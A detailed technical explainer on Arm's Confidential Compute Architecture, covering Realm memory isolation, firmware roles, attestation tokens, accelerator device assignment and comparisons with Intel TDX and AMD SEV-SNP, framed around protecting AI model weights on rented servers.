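# Arm Confidential Compute Architecture and Realms as hardware for attested AI compute

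## What a Realm is and how the hardware isolates it

The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a combination of processor features and firmware that lets a virtual machine run on a computer without the computer's operator being able to read or alter it. Arm calls a virtual machine protected in this way a Realm. A Realm can also obtain signed evidence of the firmware beneath it and the code it started with, which its owner can check remotely. Arm, a British company which licenses its processor designs to many other firms, introduced CCA in 2021 for its Armv9 generation of processors. Nvidia has since built CCA into Vera, the processor that hosts its Rubin AI accelerators.

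On a shared cloud computer, a hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides memory and processor time among them. Arm processors rank software by exception level, with applications at EL0, operating system kernels at EL1, the hypervisor at EL2 and the most privileged firmware at EL3. Before CCA, software that managed a piece of memory could also read it, according to Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024). A company that rents a server to run a language model therefore exposes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to anyone who controls the hypervisor, such as the cloud provider or an intruder who has found a bug in the hypervisor's code. Encrypting the disk and the network does not prevent this, because the processor needs the weights in readable form while it computes with them.

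Confidential computing protects code and data during processing by running them in an environment that the hardware isolates. CCA separates two rights that used to go together, so the hypervisor still manages a Realm's memory but cannot access its contents. This removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The processor and a few pieces of firmware remain in it.

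Arm designed CCA as a specification first, with chips to follow. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* reported in 2021 that Arm expected production silicon in two to three years, and that the Realm Management Extension (RME), the processor feature CCA requires, would be optional in Armv9.2.

### Four worlds

Arm's older TrustZone extension isolates a Secure world, for services that the device's makers install, from a Normal world, where the hypervisor and ordinary operating systems run. An outside developer needs a business relationship with those makers to get code into the Secure world. RME adds a Realm world, which is open to any developer, and a Root world for the Monitor, the firmware at EL3 that switches the processor between worlds.

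A world pairs a security state of the processor with a physical address space. The security state determines which address spaces the running code can reach, as Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2025) sets out in its introduction to CCA:

| Security state of the running code | Memory it can reach | Memory closed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secure (Normal world) | Non-secure only | Secure, Realm and Root |
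| Secure | Non-secure and Secure | Realm and Root |
| Realm | Non-secure and Realm | Secure and Root |
| Root | All four address spaces | None |

The hypervisor runs in the Normal world, so it cannot access Realm memory, as the top row shows. Secure and Realm code cannot access each other's memory either, so a Realm's owner does not have to rely on the device makers' services. Both can access Non-secure memory, which a Realm uses to exchange data with the host, the untrusted hypervisor and operating system that created the Realm. Root code can access all memory, so the Monitor is part of every Realm's trusted computing base. RME gives firmware at EL3 its own address space, whereas under TrustZone alone it shared the Secure one.

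### The check after translation

The processor applies these rules to each memory access. It divides physical memory into granules, which are 4 KB blocks in version 1.0 of Arm's specification, and each granule belongs to one address space at a time. The Granule Protection Table, stored in Root memory, records which address space each granule belongs to.

A program in a virtual machine uses virtual addresses. The guest operating system's page tables translate a virtual address into an intermediate physical address, which the guest treats as real memory. A second set of tables, called stage 2, translates that into the true physical address. RME adds the Granule Protection Check after both translations. The processor checks the final physical address and the address space the access targets against the granule's entry in the Granule Protection Table, then either completes the access or raises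 a Granule Protection Fault.

The hypervisor writes its own page tables, so it can point an entry at any physical address, including one inside a Realm, and the translation will succeed. The access still fails because the hardware then checks the Granule Protection Table, which the hypervisor cannot edit. Devices that read memory directly, such as network cards and AI accelerators, go through a similar check in the system's memory management unit for devices. By default they cannot reach Realm memory, and a Realm must accept a device before the firmware gives it access.

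The table records which world a granule belongs to, but not which Realm. In an article for the computing association USENIX, the researchers who verified CCA's firmware explain that storing an owner for every granule in hardware would have slowed address translation and required complex new instructions. The hardware therefore separates Realms from the host, but Arm left it to firmware to separate Realms from each other by giving each its own stage 2 tables. If that firmware mistakenly mapped one Realm's granule into another Realm, the Granule Protection Check would allow the access.

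### Host, RMM and Monitor

This firmware is the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). It runs at EL2 in the Realm world, the same level a hypervisor occupies in the Normal world. The host sets policy, deciding when to create or destroy a Realm, how much memory to give it and when to run it. The RMM validates each request from the host, edits the Realm's translation tables, and saves and restores the Realm's registers when the processor switches away from the Realm and back. Only the Monitor, which runs at EL3, can change which world owns a granule.

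This division lets the RMM stay far smaller than a full hypervisor, because existing hypervisors such as Linux's KVM still handle scheduling and device emulation. It also makes the RMM portable, because the Monitor holds the chip-specific code and Arm has defined the RMM's interfaces precisely enough for one implementation to work on all CCA systems. The host sends commands to the RMM through the Realm Management Interface (RMI). Realms use a separate interface to request attestation reports and changes to their memory.

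### The life of one granule

Suppose a running Realm needs more memory and the host has a free 4 KB granule. The command names below come from version 2.0 of the RMM specification, which was still in beta in July 2026. Price (2026), an engineer at Arm, targeted its second beta that month in version 15 of the Linux patches *Support for Arm CCA in KVM*. Version 2.0 lets the RMM adopt the host's page size, as Price (2026) noted in version 13 of the same series, so some machines may use a different granule size.

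The host first calls `RMI_GRANULE_RANGE_DELEGATE` on a range that contains only this granule. The call traps to the Monitor, which switches the processor into the Realm world and passes the request to the RMM. In the prototype described in the USENIX article, the RMM then checks its own status records to confirm that the host has not already delegated the granule, and calls the Monitor to move it. The Monitor checks that the granule is in Non-secure memory and changes its table entry to Realm. The granule is now in the DELEGATED state, where no Realm owns it and no software can observe its contents.

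At this point the host has lost access to the memory, though no Realm has used it yet. If the host tries to read the granule, its page tables may still give the right physical address, but the Granule Protection Check finds a Realm entry and the processor raises a fault. Price (2026) describes this behaviour in the Linux patch that delegates memory.

Next, the host calls `RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP`, giving the granule and the intermediate physical address at which the Realm should see it. According to *RTT map/unmap flows*, TF-RMM, the open-source reference implementation of the RMM, checks that the address lies in the Realm's protected range and places a temporary marker in the Realm's translation table, which blocks conflicting commands. It fills the granule with zeros, changes its state to DATA, and only then writes the working entry.

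A different command, `RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP_INIT`, copies the Realm's initial code and data from host memory into the Realm. It can also add them to the measurement, a cryptographic hash that later appears in the Realm's attestation token. The RMM accepts this command only before the Realm becomes active, so the host cannot use it to insert its own contents into a running Realm.

The host can take memory back at any time. `RMI_RTT_DATA_UNMAP` removes the mapping, marks the Realm's address as destroyed, discards stale copies of the translation and returns the granule to DELEGATED. The host then calls `RMI_GRANULE_RANGE_UNDELEGATE`, and the Monitor sets the table entry back to Non-secure. The host can then read the granule again, but finds none of the Realm's data there. Version 1.0 of the specification requires the RMM to wipe any granule that passes through DELEGATED on its way to another use,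 though not necessarily by writing zeros.

If the Realm later accesses the missing address, it faults to the RMM, which stops the Realm from continuing. The host cannot put another granule at that address without the Realm's consent. Otherwise, it could replace a page with contents of its own choosing while the Realm kept running.

| Event | Command in version 2.0 beta | Command in version 1.0 | State afterwards | Table entry |
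|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host gives up the granule | `RMI_GRANULE_RANGE_DELEGATE` | `RMI_GRANULE_DELEGATE` | DELEGATED | Realm |
| RMM maps it into a running Realm | `RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP` | `RMI_DATA_CREATE_UNKNOWN` | DATA | Realm |
| RMM removes it from the Realm | `RMI_RTT_DATA_UNMAP` | `RMI_DATA_DESTROY` | DELEGATED | Realm |
| Host recovers it | `RMI_GRANULE_RANGE_UNDELEGATE` | `RMI_GRANULE_UNDELEGATE` | UNDELEGATED | Non-secure |

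### Memory encryption

Access checks inside the processor don't protect data in external memory chips, so RME also requires systems to encrypt Realm, Secure and Root memory. In the basic design, each of these address spaces has one encryption context, typically a key or a "tweak" that varies the encryption, so all Realms on the machine share a context.

Memory Encryption Contexts (MEC), an Armv9.3 extension, gives each Realm its own encryption key. The RMM assigns the Realm an identifier, and every memory transaction from that Realm carries it. An encryption engine on the path to memory uses the identifier to select the matching key. Identifiers are between 1 and 16 bits long, allowing at most 65,536, so a busy machine will eventually reuse some. Before reusing one, the system must invalidate the old context and generate a new one. Arm expects early CCA deployments to make per-Realm encryption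 mandatory.

MEC adds a second barrier between Realms, which the Granule Protection Table does not separate from one another. If the RMM mapped a granule into the wrong Realm, that Realm would read it under the wrong key. But the RMM assigns the identifiers, so an attacker who had taken over the RMM could presumably select the right one.

### Planes

An owner can use Planes to separate pieces of software inside a single Realm. Each Plane has its own register state and its own permissions over the Realm's memory, but all Planes in a Realm share the same mapping from intermediate to true physical addresses. The number of Planes is fixed when the host creates the Realm.

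Plane 0 controls when the other Planes run, handles their exceptions and sets their memory permissions. In Arm's example, a Linux guest runs in Plane 1 while Plane 0 emulates a trusted platform module, a component that records measurements of each stage of the guest's boot. Ordinary Linux software in Plane 1 then cannot rewrite those measurements. Two separate Realms could do the same job, but that would mean creating and managing both.

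### What CCA guarantees

CCA guarantees a Realm confidentiality and integrity. In Arm's specification, confidentiality for memory in the protected range means that no agent outside the CCA platform can observe a change to the contents. Integrity means that the Realm never observes a change to those contents unless it wrote the new value or gave the RMM its consent. The same guarantees cover the Realm's registers.

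These protections do not cover everything that a Realm can address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* describes an address space split into a protected lower half and an upper half that the Realm shares with the host. To use devices that the host emulates, a Linux guest copies data into shared buffers, where the host can read or change it. Software in the Realm must therefore encrypt sensitive data before copying it there. CCA also cannot protect a secret that the Realm's own software reveals.

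Arm CCA does not guarantee that a Realm will be available. The host schedules the Realm and delivers its interrupts, so it can decline to run the Realm, and it can reclaim the Realm's memory at any time. The design allows this so that the host stays in control of its own machine. An operating system in TrustZone's Secure world, by contrast, can guarantee availability. The owner of a Realm that serves an AI model can therefore expect the operator to be unable to copy the weights from the Realm's protected memory, but the operator can still halt the service without warning.

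### The 2022 proof and later checks

A mistake in either the RMM or the Monitor could undo a Realm's isolation. To address this risk, researchers presented a proof in 2022 at OSDI, a leading conference on computer systems. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their article for USENIX describes a two-part argument.

They first proved that the firmware's C and assembly code behaves as a detailed specification prescribes. They then proved that the specification matches an idealised machine, which by definition rules out any breach of a Realm's confidentiality or integrity. To know what the proof guarantees, a reader needs to trust about 200 lines of Coq specification, far less than a review of the firmware would involve. The team had to develop new proof techniques for the hardest part, translation tables that several processor cores change at the same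 time. The work uncovered several latent bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. It was the first proof of the security guarantees of a confidential computing architecture. Arm paid for part of the research.

The proof assumes a strong attacker in software and none in the room. The attacker may control the hypervisor, other virtual machines and devices with direct access to memory, and may remap memory at will, but has no physical access to the machine. The researchers excluded several kinds of attack:

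- attacks on availability
- side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing
- software attacks that inject errors into the hardware
- physical attacks on memory chips, including probing them live or replaying old contents

These exclusions are serious for an owner of valuable model weights, because a cloud operator has physical access to the machine and can run its own code alongside the Realm. The proof also covers only the firmware. No processor with RME existed at the time, so the team ran the software on Arm's simulator and assumed the hardware's behaviour rather than proving it.

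For the same reason, their performance figures are estimates. The team imitated CCA's overhead on an older Arm board that could not enforce any of CCA's protections. Most workloads ran less than 8% slower than in an ordinary virtual machine. The MongoDB database slowed the most, by 18%, because it returns control to the hypervisor very often and each exit took an extra 1.5 microseconds.

The team verified an early prototype of the RMM. The RMM has changed a great deal since, and the proof does not cover those changes. TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes* list support for Planes, MEC and device assignment among the additions in recent releases, along with a driver for the device memory management unit. Version 2.0 of the specification also lets the RMM pause partway through an operation, return control to the host and resume later, which creates intermediate states that the firmware has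 to guard with markers.

The newer code has already had bugs that affect isolation. Release 0.9.0 of TF-RMM fixed an off-by-one error in the Planes code that allowed access outside the intended array of contexts, and a copying error that leaked a Realm's physical timer to the host.

Arm and the project's other contributors have kept checking the RMM in other ways. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) describes Arm's work on verifying the RMM's command interface. TF-RMM's developers use CBMC, a tool that checks all executions of a C program up to a set length for violations of stated properties. They have gradually extended it to more commands, and the notes for release 0.8.0 listed wider coverage as future work. Release 0.9.0 added automated fuzzing, which feeds the firmware large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures.

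These methods can check code that is still changing, and they are well suited to catching mistakes like the off-by-one error. When they find no errors, some may remain, because CBMC searches only up to a bound and fuzzing only samples the possible inputs. The 2022 proof covers a prototype, so it is better evidence for CCA's basic design, in which the host delegates memory and the RMM protects it, than for the firmware that a server would run in 2026.

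## How a Realm and its accelerator prove what they are

The owner of a Realm usually connects to it over a network, so an operator could run the owner's software in an ordinary virtual machine or on a simulator and claim that it was running in a Realm. Attestation gives the owner signed evidence to check before sending any secrets. The secrets should not be part of the Realm's initial contents, because the host supplies those contents and can read them before they enter the Realm.

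### The attestation token

A Realm asks the RMM for an attestation token. Version 1.0 of the RMM specification, from Arm (2024), divides the token into a platform token, which describes the machine and its firmware, and a Realm token. Each is a list of claims in a compact binary format. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, update the format for the 2.0 beta of the RMM. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without the status of a standard. These are the main claims in both versions:

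| Claim | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation ID | Platform | The design of the platform, which a verifier can look up with the manufacturer |
| Instance ID | Platform | The attestation key of this individual machine |
| Software components | Platform | A hash of each piece of firmware and the identity of its signer |
| Security lifecycle | Platform | Whether the machine is secured, in a debug state or decommissioned |
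| Configuration | Platform | Hardware options, such as the level of memory protection |
| Challenge | Realm | 64 bytes from the requester, to show that the token is new |
| Personalization value | Realm | 64 bytes set at creation, to tell apart Realms with the same initial measurement |
| Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) | Realm | A hash covering the Realm's contents and configuration at launch |
| Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) | Realm | Four running hashes that the Realm's own software can extend |

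The lifecycle claim matters because debugging can expose memory that CCA otherwise protects. A verifier should look for the secured state. It may treat some debug states as temporary, since the machine can return from them to the secured state, but a decommissioned machine cannot return to it.

The configuration claim is relevant to physical attacks, which the 2022 proof of the firmware did not cover. Frost and colleagues expect it to show whether external memory is unprotected, only encrypted, encrypted with integrity checks, or also protected against replay of old contents. An owner who does not trust the operator with physical access can refuse the weaker levels. Manufacturers choose how to encode this claim, so the verifier needs their documentation to interpret it.

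### Who signs what

Two keys sign the token. In Arm's reference design, a component that Frost and colleagues call Hardware Enforced Security (HES) holds the platform attestation key. During boot, the main bootloader measures the firmware and sends the results to HES, which stores them in isolation. HES later signs the platform token containing these measurements.

HES derives a second key pair, the Realm Attestation Key (RAK), and passes it to the RMM over a trusted channel. The RMM signs Realm tokens with the private half. To link the two signatures, the RMM hashes the RAK's public half at startup and submits the hash as the challenge for a platform token, which HES signs with the hash included. A verifier can then hash the public key in the Realm token and check that the result matches the hash in the platform token. Without this check, an attacker could take a platform token from a trustworthy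 machine and attach a Realm token signed with their own key.

The owner's fresh challenge appears only in the Realm token, because the platform token's challenge field holds the hash of the RAK. Anyone who extracted a RAK could therefore sign new Realm tokens with false measurements and attach the genuine platform token. The draft also allows a direct model in which the RMM has no signing key. For each request, the RMM hashes the Realm's claims and HES signs a new platform token containing that hash. Since release 0.6.0, TF-RMM has also let the firmware at EL3 sign Realm tokens on the RMM's behalf, according to Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026).

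### How a measurement grows

The RIM is a rolling hash. The RMM calculates its first value from some of the Realm's parameters, then updates it each time the host adds measured contents, creates a runnable virtual processor or changes the status of protected addresses. For each operation, the RMM builds a descriptor that includes the current value, and hashes it:

`M[i] = H(descriptor(M[i-1], operation i))`

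Here `M[i]` is the measurement after operation `i`, and `H` is the hash algorithm chosen for the Realm, such as SHA-256. The RIM stops changing when the Realm becomes active.

A toy version shows why a one-byte change to a kernel alters the result. In this version, the kernel fills three granules containing the numbers 20, 33 and 48. A simple rule replaces the hash. It starts from 5 and, for each granule, multiplies the current value by 7, adds the granule's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

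| Granules loaded | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 33, 48 | 55 | 14 | 45 |
| 20, 34, 48 (one granule altered) | 55 | 15 | 52 |
| 33, 20, 48 (order swapped) | 68 | 92 | 86 |

The altered second granule changes the value that goes into the third step, and therefore the final value. An attacker could defeat the toy rule by also changing the third granule from 48 to 41, which brings the final value back to 45. A cryptographic hash prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find contents that produce a chosen result.

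The RIM also depends on the order of operations, so the owner and the host must agree on how to build the Realm. Otherwise, an honest host could load the right kernel and still produce an unexpected RIM. The *Realm Virtual Machine specification* fixes details of construction, such as the block sizes a hypervisor should use, so that a verifier can calculate the expected measurement independently.

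The four REMs hold measurements made after launch. Each starts at zero, and software in the Realm can extend it with a new digest at any time. For example, a Realm could hash a configuration file and extend a REM with the digest before using the file. *arm64*, a series of Linux patches (Mujawar, 2026), adds kernel functions for reading all five measurements and extending the REMs.

### From challenge to secret

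Arm's introductory guide describes an owner who has stored software on an encrypted disk and wants to release the disk key only to a genuine Realm running the right boot code. The owner is the relying party and decides whether to release the key. A verifier, which may be a separate service, checks the evidence.

The owner first sends the Realm a fresh random number. The Realm then commonly generates its own key pair and gives the RMM a hash of its public key and the owner's number as the challenge. Arm recommends at least 32 bytes of unique data in the challenge. The hash ties the resulting token to the key the owner will use to encrypt the secret. The RAK can't be used for that encryption because it belongs to the firmware. If the challenge were only the owner's number, the host, which carries the Realm's network traffic, could copy the token and pass it off as its own. CCA leaves the choice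 of challenge to the protocol designer.

The Realm then calls `RSI_ATTESTATION_TOKEN_INIT` with the challenge and collects the token by calling `RSI_ATTESTATION_TOKEN_CONTINUE` repeatedly. Each of these repeated calls returns at most one granule of data, and the host can interrupt the process to handle other work. The Realm sends the finished token and its public key to the owner, who forwards the token to the verifier.

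The verifier makes these checks:

1. It uses the Implementation ID and Instance ID to find the machine's public key, which the manufacturer or another authorised endorser has supplied. It confirms that nobody has revoked the key and checks the signature on the platform token.
2. It hashes the RAK's public key and compares the result with the challenge in the platform token, then uses the RAK to check the signature on the Realm token.
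3. It checks that the machine is in the secured lifecycle state.
4. It compares the firmware measurements, the RIM and any relevant REMs with reference values for approved software.

The IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), another Internet-Draft, defines a format for the reference values and keys the verifier needs for the platform. The owner must supply or approve the expected RIM, since only the owner knows what the Realm should contain. A verifier can accept one exact firmware release, any release above a minimum version, or any firmware from a known signer. Accepting any firmware from a known signer is easier to maintain, but it may admit an old release with a known flaw.

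The token can include the address of a verification service. The owner should use this address only to choose among services it already trusts, because an attacker who forged a token could otherwise direct the owner to a verifier that approves the forgery.

If the verifier approves the evidence, the owner checks that the challenge matches the random number and the Realm's public key, then encrypts the disk key with that public key. Only the Realm holds the matching private key, so the host that carries the message cannot read it.

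### What a valid token leaves open

A matching RIM shows that the Realm started with the expected code, but not that the code is free of bugs. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved kernel, the RIM stays the same because it is fixed at launch. The REMs record later events only if the Realm's software reports them. Compromised software can omit an event or report a false digest, but it can't erase an earlier entry because it can only extend a REM, not reset it.

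The firmware may also change after the owner has checked it. Arm describes live firmware updates as a requirement for all initial CCA platforms. Frost and colleagues handle this by extending the component's measurement with each update, so the verifier must reconstruct the reported value from a log of firmware activity. An owner who wants to know about later updates must request new evidence.

The exchange could also be flawed even if all the firmware works as specified. If the owner skipped the check on the Realm's public key, for instance, the host could present a valid token from the Realm alongside its own key and receive the secret. Formal protocol analysis looks for such attacks across all the participants, but much of the formal work on CCA examines the firmware instead. *CAEC* (2025), a design for sharing memory between Realms, says that CCA's use of formal methods sets it apart from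 other confidential computing architectures. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) applied another bounded model checker to parts of the RMM and found that setting a suitable bound for each loop made the checks much faster. Like the 2022 proof, these checks cannot establish that the whole exchange delivers a secret to the right Realm.

### Why CCA first kept devices out

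A token that covers only the processor is not enough for most AI workloads, which compute mainly on an accelerator. CCA originally barred every device from direct access to Realm memory, because a device could leak what it read and the Realm had no standard way to identify the device or its firmware.

The Granule Protection Check could not solve this alone. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for accelerators, can place several devices behind one port and one region of memory, so checking the address does not separate them. Devices may also keep copies of data in their own caches.

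A Realm could still exchange encrypted and authenticated data with a device through the buffers it shares with the host. An accelerator needs readable data to compute, so it would have to share a key with the Realm and decrypt the data it receives. This adds copying and cryptographic work to each transfer in either direction.

Researchers have proposed other ways around the restriction. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on inspecting Realms from outside, summarises two prototypes. ACAI supports accelerators in general, using the Granule Protection Check to extend CCA's isolation to the device bus and the memory management unit for devices. CAGE supports graphics processors that share memory with the main processor, using a "shadow-task mechanism" that needs no hardware changes. ACAI is the closer fit for the large accelerators in data centres, which usually have their own memory.

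### Assigning an accelerator to a Realm

Arm's own solution is RME Device Assignment, which it added to its system requirements in November 2023. It relies on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard for PCIe devices. One accelerator can offer several interfaces, each for a different virtual machine, and TDISP governs the assignment of each interface. Security firmware on the device keeps the interfaces apart, and the RMM manages the process on the processor's side. Arm describes the following sequence:

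1. The host configures the interface while it is unlocked, much as it would for an ordinary virtual machine.
2. The host hands over to the RMM, which opens a secure channel to the device's security firmware.
3. The RMM locks the interface over this channel. The host can no longer change the configuration, so it cannot show the Realm one set-up and then switch to another.
4. The RMM retrieves the device's identity and configuration. The host stores this evidence, while the RMM keeps a digest so that the Realm can detect tampering.
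5. The Realm fetches the evidence, checks it against the digest and decides whether to trust the device. It tells the RMM its decision.
6. If the Realm accepts, the RMM connects the interface to the Realm's stage 2 translation tables through the device memory management unit.
7. The RMM starts the interface, which can now read and write the Realm's memory directly.

The evidence in step 4 includes the device's certificates and firmware measurements. A Realm that accepts an accelerator adds it to its trusted computing base and must then trust it to keep the Realm's data away from other interfaces, which may belong to other customers.

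Some devices cache address translations and send physical addresses to the processor. A malicious device could send an address in another Realm's memory, and the Granule Protection Check would allow the access. CCA therefore adds a Device Permission Table, which records which Realm may use each granule through a device.

If the device detects a security violation after locking, it can put the interface into an error state. The interface can leave that state only through a reset, which clears the Realm's confidential data from the device. The host can also take the device back at any time, and the device must erase the same data before it returns to the unlocked state.

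### Encrypting the link

An accelerator on a separate chip exchanges data with the processor over wires that someone with physical access could probe. PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects this traffic from reading, alteration and replay.

The sixth step in Arm's guide appears to contain an error. It has the RMM set up an IDE link if the device is integrated into the same chip as the processor, but elsewhere the guide requires protection for discrete devices, which are on a separate chip. *RME System Architecture* (Arm, 2025) requires IDE support on the port that serves external devices, but not in integrated PCIe devices. Slides from Arm (2024) also call for IDE or similar protection on links to devices outside the chip. The step should therefore refer to discrete devices.

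The CCA platform generates the encryption keys. The RMM sends them to the device over the secure channel from step 2. The Monitor programs them into the processor's PCIe port because the port's key registers differ between chips.

The port also marks each request with a bit that shows whether it belongs to trusted traffic. It accepts this bit on incoming requests only if they arrive over a locked and secure IDE connection, apart from exceptions that trusted firmware can configure. Otherwise, it clears the bit or rejects the request. A request without the bit counts as Non-secure, so the Granule Protection Check keeps it out of Realm memory. If the host alters certain sensitive settings on the port, the hardware marks all of the port's IDE connections as insecure. The host can interrupt the accelerator's work this way but does not gain access to the data.

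In December 2025, Arm extended device assignment to coherent devices, which share the processor's view of memory and can cache Realm data. The initial version covers devices that use CHI, Arm's interconnect protocol. Here too, links that an attacker could physically probe need encryption and integrity protection. If an interface enters the error state, the device must mark any Realm data in its cache as corrupt before returning it, so that the processor does not use it as valid data.

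### Carrying the device's proof to the owner

The Realm checks the accelerator locally, but a remote owner needs to know the result, and the CCA token does not yet provide a standard way to report it. Frost and colleagues list a device token as future work. Their draft has an optional claim for components that join the platform while it is running, such as memory devices, but that claim describes the platform, not the accelerators a particular Realm has accepted.

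An owner can close this gap through the Realm's software. The Realm's initial code could include a rule to accept only accelerators with approved firmware, and a matching RIM would then show that the Realm started with that rule. The Realm could also forward the accelerator's signed evidence to the owner, or add the evidence's hash to a REM and request a new token. In each case, the owner relies on the Realm's code to check the accelerator correctly and on the accelerator's manufacturer to certify genuine hardware. The owner should release valuable data, such as model weights, only after this check.

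The firmware for device assignment is still young. Trusted Firmware lists device assignment as a new feature in release 0.8.0 of TF-RMM, which follows an alpha version of the 1.1 specification. The same release fixed many bugs in the feature, including errors in locking, state transitions, random number use and key length validation. The developers have moved the code that communicates with devices to EL0, the least privileged level, which should limit the damage from any remaining bugs in that code.

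## How CCA compares with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) also provide confidential virtual machines. Like CCA, both keep the hypervisor out of the virtual machine and give its owner signed evidence to check. The three designs divide the work between hardware and firmware differently, and different companies vouch for the result.

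### How TDX and SEV-SNP work

TDX first appeared in Intel's 4th Gen Xeon Scalable processors. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that TDX adds a processor mode for the TDX Module, Intel-signed firmware that does much the same job as CCA's RMM. The host calls the Module to build, measure and destroy protected virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains. The Module saves and clears a trust domain's registers whenever the processor switches to other work. Each trust domain has its own key, which the processor uses to encrypt data on its way to main memory.

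TDX relies on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel technology that isolates part of an application in an "enclave", to sign its evidence. Every trust domain's trusted computing base therefore includes a few Intel enclaves.

SEV-SNP is the third generation of AMD's design. The original SEV kept only a virtual machine's memory confidential. SEV-ES also protected the virtual machine's registers, and SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner and permissions of each page of memory. A small security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. It is an Arm Cortex-A5, but AMD's design does not use CCA.

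| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ownership | TDX Module, backed by access checks in the processor | Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page | Granule Protection Table between worlds, RMM between Realms |
| Trusted firmware | TDX Module, on the main cores | Firmware on a separate security processor | RMM and Monitor, on the main cores |
| Firmware signer | Intel | AMD | Varies with the chip |
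| Memory encryption | One key per virtual machine | One key per virtual machine | One context per world, or one per Realm on chips with Memory Encryption Contexts |
| Memory integrity | Processor detects tampering, but not the return of old contents | Table blocks writes by other software, with no cryptographic check | Varies with the chip, and the token reports the level |
| Launch measurement | One | One | One (the RIM) |
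| Runtime measurements | Four registers | None built in | Four registers (the REMs) |
| Divisions inside the virtual machine | Up to three nested virtual machines | Four privilege levels | Planes |
| Device assignment | TDX Connect | SEV-TIO | RME Device Assignment |

SEV-SNP separates customers' virtual machines in hardware, which records the owner of each memory page and blocks access by other virtual machines. CCA and TDX leave this separation to firmware, but TDX always adds a second barrier by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with its own key. CCA does so only on chips that include an optional extension.

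SEV-SNP has no built-in registers for measurements made after launch. An owner can provide them with software running at the highest of the four privilege levels, such as Linux's Secure VM Service Module, which can emulate a trusted platform module for the rest of the guest. Arm's example use of Planes works in much the same way.

TDX Connect, SEV-TIO and RME Device Assignment all use the TDISP protocol, so an accelerator maker can support all three with largely the same device firmware. Attested devices are new on Intel machines too. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues wrote that devices were outside a trust domain's boundary and that Intel planned to change this in a later version. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) reports what the company calls the industry's first demonstration of TDISP with Azure Boost, its own networking and storage hardware. The demonstration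 used 6th Gen Xeon processors and reached up to 400 gigabits per second, partly because the virtual machine no longer had to copy data through shared buffers. The device handled network traffic, so the result does not show how an AI accelerator would perform.

### One maker or many

Intel designs the processor, writes and signs the trusted firmware, and certifies the keys behind the attestation evidence. A TDX verifier can get certificates, revocation lists and firmware information from a single Intel service. Customers can read the TDX Module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must still trust Intel's signed version to match it. AMD plays a similar role for SEV-SNP.

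Arm licenses the CCA architecture, and chipmakers supply the rest. Nvidia designed Vera's processor cores itself. Microsoft built its Cobalt 200 processor around Arm's Neoverse V3 design but added its own memory controller (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025, *Announcing Cobalt 200*). Each chipmaker needs its own root of trust, the hardware and keys that all attestation evidence depends on.

Who makes the processor affects whom an owner must trust. When Microsoft runs a server with an Intel processor, Intel vouches for the hardware, so Microsoft cannot simply issue false evidence. But Microsoft designs Cobalt 200 and also runs the servers that contain it. An owner who used a Realm there for protection against the operator would still have to trust Microsoft as the manufacturer, unless an independent party endorsed the keys and firmware. Nvidia's Vera separates these roles when another company operates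 it. Nvidia also makes the accelerators attached to Vera, so an owner can rely on one manufacturer for both, but a failure at Nvidia could then undermine all of the evidence.

Firmware quality may also vary between chip makers. TF-RMM gives them a common, open starting point, but they can modify it or stay on an old release. The Monitor also contains code specific to each chip, which testing on another maker's hardware would not cover. A fix to TF-RMM, such as the one for the Planes error in release 0.9.0, protects a server only after its maker has signed a new build and its operator has installed it. Intel's customers also have to wait for operators to install fixes, but they have only one firmware supplier to follow.

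Chips that support CCA can offer different protections, because some lack per-Realm encryption, Planes, device assignment or stronger memory integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* lists both ordinary and coherent device assignment among Vera's features. Bilgin and Stemen confirmed that Cobalt 200 supports CCA but did not list which CCA features it includes. Intel's and AMD's features also vary, but mainly between generations of each company's products.

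A CCA verifier has more work because it needs separate keys, reference values and documentation for each chip maker. Even if every maker adopted the IETF's draft format for endorsements, the verifier would still have to decide which makers to trust. In return, owners can choose among suppliers. They can write software for one Realm interface and one token format, then move it between CCA chips with far less change than a move from TDX to SEV-SNP would need.

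### A CCA interface without CCA hardware

Software can also offer CCA's interface on a chip that lacks CCA. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), from Huawei and several Chinese research institutions, did this on older Arm servers in *virtCCA*. They expected CCA chips to take years to reach cloud companies, and existing Arm servers, such as those with Amazon's Graviton processors, to stay in use long afterwards.

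virtCCA runs confidential virtual machines in TrustZone's Secure world. Its TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM) takes the place of the RMM. The TMM's commands have the same inputs, functions, return values and error handling as CCA's, so software written for virtCCA needs few changes to run on CCA.

TrustZone's memory controller can mark at most eight regions as secure or non-secure, so, unlike CCA's hardware, it cannot track ownership granule by granule. virtCCA instead sets aside a fixed block of memory when the machine starts. When the host asks for memory for a confidential virtual machine, the TMM allocates it from this block and copies in any initial contents.

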